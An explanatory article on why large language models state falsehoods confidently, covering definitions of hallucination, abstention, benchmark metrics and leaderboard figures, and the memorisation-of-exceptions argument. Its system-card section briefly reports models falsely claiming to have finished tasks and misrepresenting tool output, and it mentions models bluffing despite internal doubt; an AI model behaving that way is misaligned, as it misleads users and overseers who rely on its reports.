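# Why large language models still state falsehoods with confidence, and why correcting them one error at a time is costly

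## How a language model learns, and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on them. They answer many questions correctly, but they give some false answers just as confidently. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots, on 11 November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. A diagram in the paper shows "Production Guild of Great Britain", a film and television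 trade body, and "I don't know", which a model without that knowledge could have given as its answer.

Researchers call such answers hallucinations. How developers build a program has a good deal to do with why it invents an expansion for a four-letter abbreviation instead of leaving the matter open.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text: a short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word splits into several. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole reply comes out in this way, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step:

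p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the final token given all the earlier ones.

A language model's errors depend a lot on how much of the preceding text it can use. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, used only the previous two words. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He", which should continue with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both, so if the two sentences are equally common, a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time. Current models use many thousands of words at once and rarely make this kind of error.

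The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are numbers that determine how the incoming tokens turn into a prediction. A model usually has billions of them; the "27B" in the name of Google's Gemma 3 27B stands for 27 billion. Pretraining, the first training stage, sets their values. The developer assembles a very large collection of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The adjustments aim to lower the average penalty, where the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

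OpenAI's summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that pretraining supplies only examples of fluent language, with no "true/false" labels. The model stores Einstein's birthday and the rules of English grammar across the same parameters, rather than keeping facts in a list that anyone could look up and amend. Kalai and colleagues observe that a neural network is less reliable than a database of publication titles would be. They give the example of a model that has to continue "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" when the date is absent from its training text. The model must still assign probabilities to possible continuations, and a date usually follows those words. The result will be correctly formatted and spelled, but very probably wrong.

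### From predictor to chatbot

Pretraining produces a base model. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes it as an initial chatbot that applies the next-word predictor repeatedly. It continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Given an exam question, for example, it could reasonably continue with more exam questions.

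Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model responds. Developers usually start by having people or other models write good replies to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those replies token by token, as in pretraining. Next, human raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher with this second model. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded behavior more probable. In recent models, much of the reward comes from checked answers instead. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known result, or at a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training raises the probability of the steps in the successful attempts.

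All of this changes the same parameters that pretraining set, and Horokh and Rizzo list reducing hallucinations among its important goals, for instance by having the model express uncertainty. How much it reduces them depends on what the reward can detect. A rater who has never heard of PGGB cannot tell a real expansion of the acronym from an invented one, and may well prefer the reply that sounds more helpful.

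Developers have also relied on scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computing power to make models more capable. According to OpenAI, scaling eliminates spelling mistakes and unmatched parentheses because spelling and parentheses follow consistent patterns. OpenAI says rare, arbitrary facts, such as a pet's birthday, remain a source of error because they follow no pattern.

### The definition and its neighbours

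A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Plausible here means only that the statement sounds like an answer. Claude's investment fund does not contain a word beginning with B, but it still reads like the name of something. The definition excludes fiction that a user has asked for, as well as guesses that the model labels as guesses (see the hard cases below).

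Older work used the word differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. By 2022 the standard definition, as given in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), was content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Under that definition, a true answer can count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose stating in each case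 what the answer has to agree with, which for a question such as the one about PGGB is the real world.

Unfaithful summaries therefore overlap with hallucinations. In another of their examples, an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded them. Anyone can check this summary by reading the article, whereas a bare claim about four letters comes with no source text to check. Faithfulness is also stricter than truth, since a summary that adds a correct fact from elsewhere is unfaithful without being false.

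Slips of spelling, counting and arithmetic are harder to separate from hallucinations than they look. "Greatings", an example from Kalai and colleagues, is an error but asserts nothing. "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" makes a false claim, and they are willing to call it a hallucination. But the model makes this mistake because it receives tokens rather than letters, so it counts letters poorly. A general procedure for counting would correct all such mistakes at once, unlike mistakes about a stranger's birthday, which no procedure can work out.

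A model may also repeat a falsehood from its training text, such as a popular myth. This copied error counts as a hallucination too, because the reader still gets a plausible false statement, but cleaner training text would help against it. Invented errors arise differently. Three chatbots gave three unrelated expansions of PGGB, which is hard to explain by a single faulty source. OpenAI reports similar variation within a single chatbot, which gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong. Horokh and Rizzo set copied errors aside as more predictable and less interesting, and the theory they present assumes training text with no errors.

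A lie requires a speaker who believes one thing and asserts another in order to deceive, but next-token prediction can produce a falsehood without any such belief or intent. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the phrase "honest mistakes" for errors in which the model's internal confidence is high. They cite an experiment in which other researchers trained models to confess to intentional violations of safety rules and found that the training did not carry over to hallucinations. They interpret this to mean that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. This interpretation fits the evidence but does not cover every case. The same paper documents that confidence signals extracted from models distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so models state some false answers confidently despite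 a usable sign of doubt, which in a person would perhaps be closest to bluffing.

Researchers disagree about the term "hallucination". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes the objection that a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. Some researchers prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation", the clinical word for false stories that fill gaps in memory. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) keeps "hallucination" as the general term and reserves "confabulation" for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded.

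### Abstention

An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says the model does not know. It is the only reply that is always available to a model and never false, so Horokh and Rizzo conclude that a model that answers everything with "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of zero. Such a model is useless, because users want one that abstains when asked about PGGB but answers when asked for the capital of France.

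Requests for clarification also count as abstentions, although people do not always treat them that way. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with public parameters on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without its subject. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", to which the sensible reply is to ask which chief. The two human raters had labelled many such replies as incorrect answers, and because both made the same mistake, their high agreement concealed it. A later audit reclassified 247 of the 1,420 factual replies as abstentions.

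### Two hard cases

Some answers are vague and partly true. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a widely used test called SimpleQA, classes a definite but wrong figure such as "113k" as incorrect, and "more than 50k" as not attempted. Similarly, if the true number is above 50,000, "more than 50k" does not meet the definition of a hallucination, because it is true, though unhelpful.

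Longer answers mix true and false claims, so it helps to check them one by one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a reply that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The description of the novels is fair, but Jon Fosse won the prize. On their account, one false claim makes the whole reply a hallucination. ChatGPT's answer about PGGB is a hallucination for the same reason. It correctly said that the letters can mean different things, but then gave a meaning that does not exist. This yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how harmful an error is. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, compares two errors in a summary of a medical consultation. Falsely recording that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, but falsely recording that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not.

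The other hard case is a wrong answer that the chatbot hedges. Suppose a user asks for a stranger's birthday, the chatbot replies "I would guess 10 September", and the date is wrong. SimpleQA marks that incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, does the same when the reply commits to a wrong answer, but treats a reply that offers several candidates and settles on none as not attempted. Kim and colleagues object to counting hedged errors as hallucinations because a hedge, unlike a confident statement, gives the reader a cue to check the answer. Yona and colleagues call the hedged error "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Liu and colleagues support this side with a logical point, that "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims, and X being false does not refute the first.

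If a model answers "I would guess 10 September" and the date is wrong, the answer is an error but not a hallucination, because the model did not present it as fact. Most papers do not define the term this way. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, although 23 of the 24 authors they surveyed agreed that it should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty.

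Exempting hedged errors would mean little if a model could qualify by putting "I would guess" before every answer. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask for hedges that vary with the model's uncertainty about each answer. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested fell far short of that, giving about three quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40% of the time. When a question lacked its subject, so that the model had to guess who or what the user meant, 27% of wrong answers were hedged, barely more than the 22% for complete questions. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and had set the reasoning models to their lowest effort. In this sample, whether hedged errors count as hallucinations affects about a quarter of the errors,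 and the rest count under either definition.

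## How hallucination is measured, and where models stand in late 2026

Even when testers agree on a definition, the hallucination rate they report depends on which questions they ask and what they divide the number of wrong answers by. Published rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 range from about 1% to about 80%, and they could all be correct.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, separately measures how much a model gets right and how it behaves when it cannot get the answer right. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model answers each question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares the reply with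 the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. There is no separate grade for a wrong guess that the model labels as a guess.

Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these grades:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. Accuracy is a poor predictor of this rate. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that two of its models had nearly the same accuracy, 22% and 24%, but one gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions and the other to 75%.

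A model can improve while its hallucination rate goes up, if the rate is calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. After more training, it correctly answers 30 of the questions on which it used to abstain, and its other responses don't change. It still gives 10 wrong answers but now abstains on only 10 questions, so its rate is 10/20, or 50%.

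The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and counts an abstention as zero, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would score zero. A guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Giving right and wrong answers equal weight is a choice, and it affects which model comes out ahead.

### Three models on the current board

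Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of the model's responses are wrong. The other 9% are partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The two next-highest effort settings give much the same result.

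When Fable 5.2 does not have the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time, but it gives wrong answers to only about 12% of all questions. A reader who sees only the 57% would probably think much worse of the model than one who sees only the 12%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, but its accuracy must be well below Fable's. The three best net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64. At a 4% hallucination rate, Argon would have beaten that score if its accuracy were above about 66%. Out of 100 questions, Argon therefore answers at most about 66 correctly, gets between one and four wrong, and leaves about a third or more without a full answer.

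Which of the two is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Argon's accuracy is 65%, it is more reliable than Fable once a wrong answer does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If its accuracy is 50%, the threshold rises to 2.9 times. A wrong answer about a medicine's dose could easily do more harm than that, while one in a pub quiz does about as much as the net score assumes.

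LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the board, at 8%. A model that small can store far fewer facts than Fable or Argon, but it can get a low rate by abstaining. Suppose it answered 5 questions in 100 correctly. An 8% rate would mean between seven and eight wrong answers among the other 95, and about 87 abstentions or partial answers. It would then give more wrong answers than right ones, even though its rate is one seventh of Fable's. The same is true of any model with an 8% rate and an accuracy below about 7.4%.

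An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an older version of the leaderboard, according to Artificial Analysis. A low rate is much more impressive in a model that also answers many questions correctly.

News reports often treat the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that Carbon, another Google model, not yet on general release, "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly. Voss also reports that this was the lowest rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%, so Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. The same misreading would overstate Fable 5.2's errors by more, because it gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions but has a hallucination rate of 57%.

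### The trend since November 2025

Scores were far lower when the test came out. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement of 16 November 2025, reports that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, only slightly above zero, and xAI's Grok 4 had the best accuracy, about 39%.

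No company led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the three most accurate models. Even so, Artificial Analysis put their hallucination rates at more than three times Haiku's, or at least about 80%.

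Fable 5.2 has since reached 79%, about twice the best accuracy at launch, but on a different set of questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with 3,000 in version 1.1. It removed questions that models had largely mastered and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and fixed others that were ambiguous or had errors. Artificial Analysis warns that the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

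The change affects the three figures differently. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, removing 30 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 43% and its net score from 40 to 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because correct answers don't count towards it. In practice the rate can also change, since the new questions may be harder to recognise as unanswerable.

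Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the rise in the best accuracy from about 39% to 79% probably understates the improvement, though it is hard to say by how much.

The hallucination rates suggest that much of the improvement, at least in Anthropic's models, came from answering more questions correctly, rather than from abstaining on a larger share of the rest. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch and a net score just above zero, which together imply that it got about a third of the questions right and nearly as many wrong. Fable 5.2 gets only about 12% wrong, but its rate, at roughly 57%, is no lower than that of Opus a year earlier. The comparison is rough, since the questions differ and the ones Fable still can't answer may be unusually misleading. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% shows that a model can have a far lower rate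 without giving up most of its knowledge, provided Argon's accuracy is anywhere near the upper limit of 66%.

### What developers report

Developers run their own tests before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards, which describe the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on the public AA-Omniscience questions, without search. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the error bars.

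The two models had similar net scores, but Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Because the net scores were so close, the additional answers must have been wrong about as often as they were right. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether they are compared by accuracy or by the number of false statements.

Mythos 5.1 improved on a second measure in the same document. Anthropic had other models put it through about 4,100 simulated scenarios and score its behavior on a ten-point scale. One score covers input hallucination, Anthropic's term for inventing or misrepresenting the contents of a file, the output of a tool or something the user said earlier. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models, and that it less often falsely claimed to have finished a task. These results are consistent with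 its extra wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall rather than faithfulness to a text.

OpenAI has also tested its models on requests like those people send to ChatGPT. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that several newer ones have since replaced. According to the news site Aigazine, a grading model with web access marked 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims as incorrect and 5.8% of its responses as having at least one major error. The rates for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version in between, did worst, at 1.5% and 8.8%.

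A response usually makes several claims, and it contains an error if any one of them is wrong. If each of seven claims has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%. That is close to the figure for GPT-5.2, but real errors may not be independent, and OpenAI counts only major errors when it measures whole responses.

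The two measures were much closer together in an earlier chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which compares GPT-5 with older models on real ChatGPT requests with web access. For GPT-5's thinking version, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses had a major error. A typical response had more than seven claims, so if errors were independent, over a quarter of responses would have contained at least one. Most of the wrong claims must therefore have been minor or concentrated in the same responses. For o3, an older reasoning model, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had a major error.

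The chart also counts correct claims per response, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to make a mistake. GPT-5's faster version had a major error in 11.6% of responses, against 20.6% for GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims, 5.9 per response against 6.8. Shorter answers may explain some of its advantage, but not all of it, because its share of incorrect claims was also lower, at 9.6% against 12.9%.

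OpenAI's two sets of results give GPT-5's thinking version hallucination rates of 4.5% and 1.1% of claims. A fourfold gap for the same model in the same company's tests is a good reason not to compare figures from different documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes in its section on safety tests that graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones.

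### Why such different rates can all be right

The table lists some of these rates alongside two for summarisation, where the model is given the source document. The summarisation rates come from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, as reported by Voss.

| Model | Task | Rate is a share of | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Requests like those in ChatGPT | All claims | 0.8% | Aigazine |
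| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Requests like those in ChatGPT | All responses (major errors) | 5.8% | Aigazine |
| GPT-5, thinking version | Real ChatGPT requests, with web access | All claims | 4.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summarising a document | Summaries | 3.3% | Voss |
| GPT-5.4 | Summarising a document | Summaries | 7% | Voss |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience v1.1, no search | Responses that were not correct | 4% | Artificial Analysis |
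| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1, no search | Responses that were not correct | about 57% (calculated) | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original AA-Omniscience | Responses that were not correct | about 80% or more | Artificial Analysis |

GPT-5 appears near both ends of this range, partly because the rates use different denominators. On the original AA-Omniscience, its accuracy was no higher than Grok 4's, so it failed to answer at least 61% of the questions correctly. If it gave a wrong answer to 80% of those, it was wrong on about half of all the questions. The same answers can therefore produce a rate of 80% or about 50%, depending on the denominator.

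The rest of the gap, from about half down to a few per cent, comes from differences between the tests. Artificial Analysis picks difficult questions, whereas ChatGPT's users mostly ask easier ones. A request for help with a cover letter, for example, gives the model few opportunities to get an obscure fact wrong. With web access, the model can also look up facts it would otherwise have to recall. Finally, OpenAI calculates its rate per claim, and many claims are easy, whereas each AA-Omniscience question asks for one hard fact. Because all three differences are present at once, we cannot tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

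## Why exceptions are hard for a system that learns patterns

Models still get questions wrong for different reasons, and the reason affects what could fix the error. A stranger's birthday, for example, is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no pattern in other data predicts it. A model can get the format right and rule out 31 February, but it needs a record of the birth to identify the correct date.

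An exception breaks a pattern that holds for most similar cases. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". A familiar riddle with one detail altered is also an exception. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) starts from a riddle about a cowboy who arrives in town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick. Anyone can solve the altered riddle by reading it carefully, but the past tense of "go" has to be memorized.

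An outlier is a case unlike anything in the training data. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of a driverless-car accident involving an overturned double trailer, taken from a Wall Street Journal video. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the video that the system had not trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer. A person would at least have noticed something big in the middle of the road.

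Finally, some questions have no answer. If a user asks who was king of France in 1900, no stored name could be correct, because France was a republic, and the model should say so.

### The argument from exceptions

The argument that developers must fix such errors one at a time has five numbered premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. Training favours patterns that serve many examples.
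2. An exception cannot be derived from the pattern, so the model must store it separately.
3. Storing it takes repetition or spare capacity (room in the model's parameters), and rare cases lack both.
4. Where the model has not stored the exception, the pattern supplies a fluent wrong answer.
5. Hence no general rule repairs these errors, and each needs its own correction.

Premise 1 follows fairly directly from the aim of pretraining, which is to lower the average penalty. Making "-ed" more probable after a verb stem helps with thousands of verbs, while making "went" more probable helps with only one. But "go" is so common that "went" still accounts for a noticeable part of the average. An irregular verb that appears three times in the whole collection hardly affects the average.

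The other premises draw on a long dispute about English verbs, Marcus's essays about outliers, and a theorem by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. None of these authors defends the whole argument, and Marcus's view of outliers conflicts with premise 5.

### Learning "went"

In 1986, the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland asked in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* whether a neural network could learn the past tense without being given a rule. Their network had 460 input units, which coded the sounds of a verb, and 460 output units, which coded the sounds of its past tense. An adjustable connection linked each input unit to each output unit. Whenever an output unit gave the wrong value, training slightly changed the strength of its connections from the active input units.

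Training began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds the network did well on all ten. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and performance on the irregular verbs dropped. For about 20 rounds the network favoured forms such as "gived" over forms such as "gave", because training on the regular verbs was changing connections that the irregular verbs also relied on. It slowly recovered, and after 190 rounds on all 420 verbs it made almost no errors on them.

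Rumelhart and McClelland also tested their model on 86 less common verbs that were not in its training data. It produced "catched" and "digged", but also "clung" for "cling" and "wept" for "weep", which follow minor patterns found in verbs it was trained on. Verbs such as "go" and "see" were the hardest to learn. They explained that the general tendencies "must be overcome in a different way for each of them". This is close to premise 5, but it describes learning rather than later repair. The same training procedure handled all the verbs, without anyone correcting "goed" by hand.

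Two years later, Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, argued that a single network was the wrong design. They held that people generate regular forms by a rule that applies to any verb, and memorise irregular forms one by one. People can learn an irregular past tense only by hearing it, and probably need to hear it often to remember it. This would explain why the ten most common English verbs are all irregular, and why verbs tend to become regular as they fall out of use. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way repetition could help: each time listeners hear "went" where they might have expected "go-ed", they get indirect evidence against "go-ed". Rare verbs provide less of this evidence.

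Pinker and Prince also give a reason to qualify premise 2. Many irregular verbs are only moderately common, and a few are rare. They suggest that these verbs survived because they resemble one another, which makes them easier to remember. A speaker who knows "clung" and "flung" could guess "slung", even though it is an exception to the "-ed" rule, but no similar verbs would help them guess "went".

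They criticized the network's handling of regular verbs more harshly. They counted 24 failures on the 72 regular verbs it had not seen in training. It produced "membled" for "mailed", for example, and gave no clear answer for six verbs, including "jump". Rumelhart and McClelland had counted 60 successes, because they accepted a verb if the right form was among the network's answers. By either count, the network had not fully learned the most regular pattern in the data, so its mistakes were poor evidence about exceptions in particular.

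Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the exercise with a more modern network and 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular. They trained it on 80% of the verbs for 100 passes, in two versions. It learned at least 97.6% of the irregular verbs in its training set and got about 99% of unseen regular verbs right. It got only 28.6% of unseen irregular verbs right, and all its errors there were regular endings, such as "throwed". Most of the ones it got right had close relatives in the training set, as "retold" has in "told". The network was slow to settle on some verbs, and switched between "flied" and "flew" several times before it kept to "flew" from pass 70.

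These results are the main reply to premise 3. A network can store well over a hundred exceptions among thousands of regular verbs without losing the regular pattern, and networks with more parameters can store more. But Kirov and Cotterell trained their network on every verb 100 times, while a stranger's birthday may appear only once in a language model's training text. How many repetitions a model needs, and how far greater size makes up for too few, are empirical questions.

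Smaller studies suggest that premise 1 is a matter of degree. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) tested whether rules stop working once the exceptions pass a certain number, as one theory of language learning predicts. Instead, the accuracy of a small model called BabyBERTa fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, and extra passes over the same data raised accuracy. In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2025) trained models on Spanish verbs with 10%, 50% or 90% irregular forms. Given invented verbs, people consistently preferred regular endings, but the models preferred irregular ones more as the share of irregular forms in the training data grew. What counts as the pattern therefore depends partly on what the developer puts in the training data.

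Psychologists never settled the original dispute. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who had won. But both sides accepted that a learner cannot derive "went" from the "-ed" pattern and has to encounter the word itself, and this point matters more for language models than the outcome.

### Why accurate learning requires memorising

Neural networks typically fit 95–100% of their training examples, including those with wrong labels. To explain this, Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that if rare cases together make up enough of the data, a learner needs to memorise them to get close to the lowest possible error. Machine-learning courses, by contrast, long taught memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, which is the ability to handle new cases.

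To follow Feldman's reasoning, suppose a program learns to label photographs, and the class "bird" consists of many small groups, each showing one species from one angle in one kind of setting. A few groups are common and very many are rare, which gives the data a long tail. Feldman assumes that the program may be unable to label a group accurately until it has seen at least one member. Some groups will appear exactly once in the training set.

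A group that appears once in n photographs may make up roughly one in n of all photographs, in which case it will probably appear again and storing its label will help. But the group may also be so rare that it will almost never appear again. One photograph isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the program can keep the useful labels only by keeping the useless ones too, and storing a label it never uses does very little harm.

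This also explains why networks memorise some wrong labels. A network can infer the right label for a mislabelled photograph if the data contains many others from the same group, but not if the photograph is the only one. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training. A developer therefore can't simply train the network to memorise rare truths and ignore rare mistakes.

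Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to memorise. In a simplified form:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a group that appeared once in the training set. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, meaning the only example from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that memorised none of the one-offs would guess about 90% of them wrong. Its error would be about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, above a minimum of about 15%.

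To test the theory, researchers need to measure memorisation. Feldman defines it as the probability that a model labels an example correctly after training with that example, minus the probability after training without it. If the probabilities are 95% and 10%, the score is 0.85. Retraining a network many times for every example would take far too long. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a given photograph, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

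About 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test photographs on which a single training photograph made a large difference, usually one that looked similar. The theory predicts such pairs. But the gap of 0.8 points is fairly small, and memorisation mattered much less for handwritten digits, which vary less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

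Feldman's result supports premise 2, because in the theorem only memory gives the right label for some rare cases. It fits premise 3 less well, because it gives a reason for successful networks to store even examples they have seen only once. Kalai and colleagues use facts seen only once in a proof about hallucinations.

Applying the result to language models takes some care. A program can use a photograph of a rare bird to label the next photograph of that bird, but a model cannot use one person's birthday to predict anyone else's. Feldman's learner also has to choose a label every time, whereas a chatbot can say it does not know.

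### When the familiar answer wins

According to premise 4, a model that has not stored an exception falls back on the pattern. Writing "throwed" instead of "threw" is a simple example, and altered riddles provide another. Fascendini and colleagues gave nine language models 30 riddles and 30 altered versions, ten times each. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while a hundred people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time.

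Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model had memorised the riddles by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This does not quite fit premise 4, which attributes the errors to missing storage. "Friday" as the name of a horse is itself an exception, but the models had stored it so well that it became a pattern, and the altered riddle was an exception to that pattern.

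The models were also able to do the reasoning. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. In one puzzle, an island has chameleons of three colours. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the solver must work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot if the three groups number 13, 15 and 17, but they can if the groups number 15, 15 and 17, because the two equal groups can pair off. Models that solved the originals often reused parts of the old solution on the easy versions. Malek and colleagues then rewrote some of the easy puzzles with a different setting and the same logic, turning the chameleons into football fans, for example. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles, so the familiar wording was causing at least some of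 the failures.

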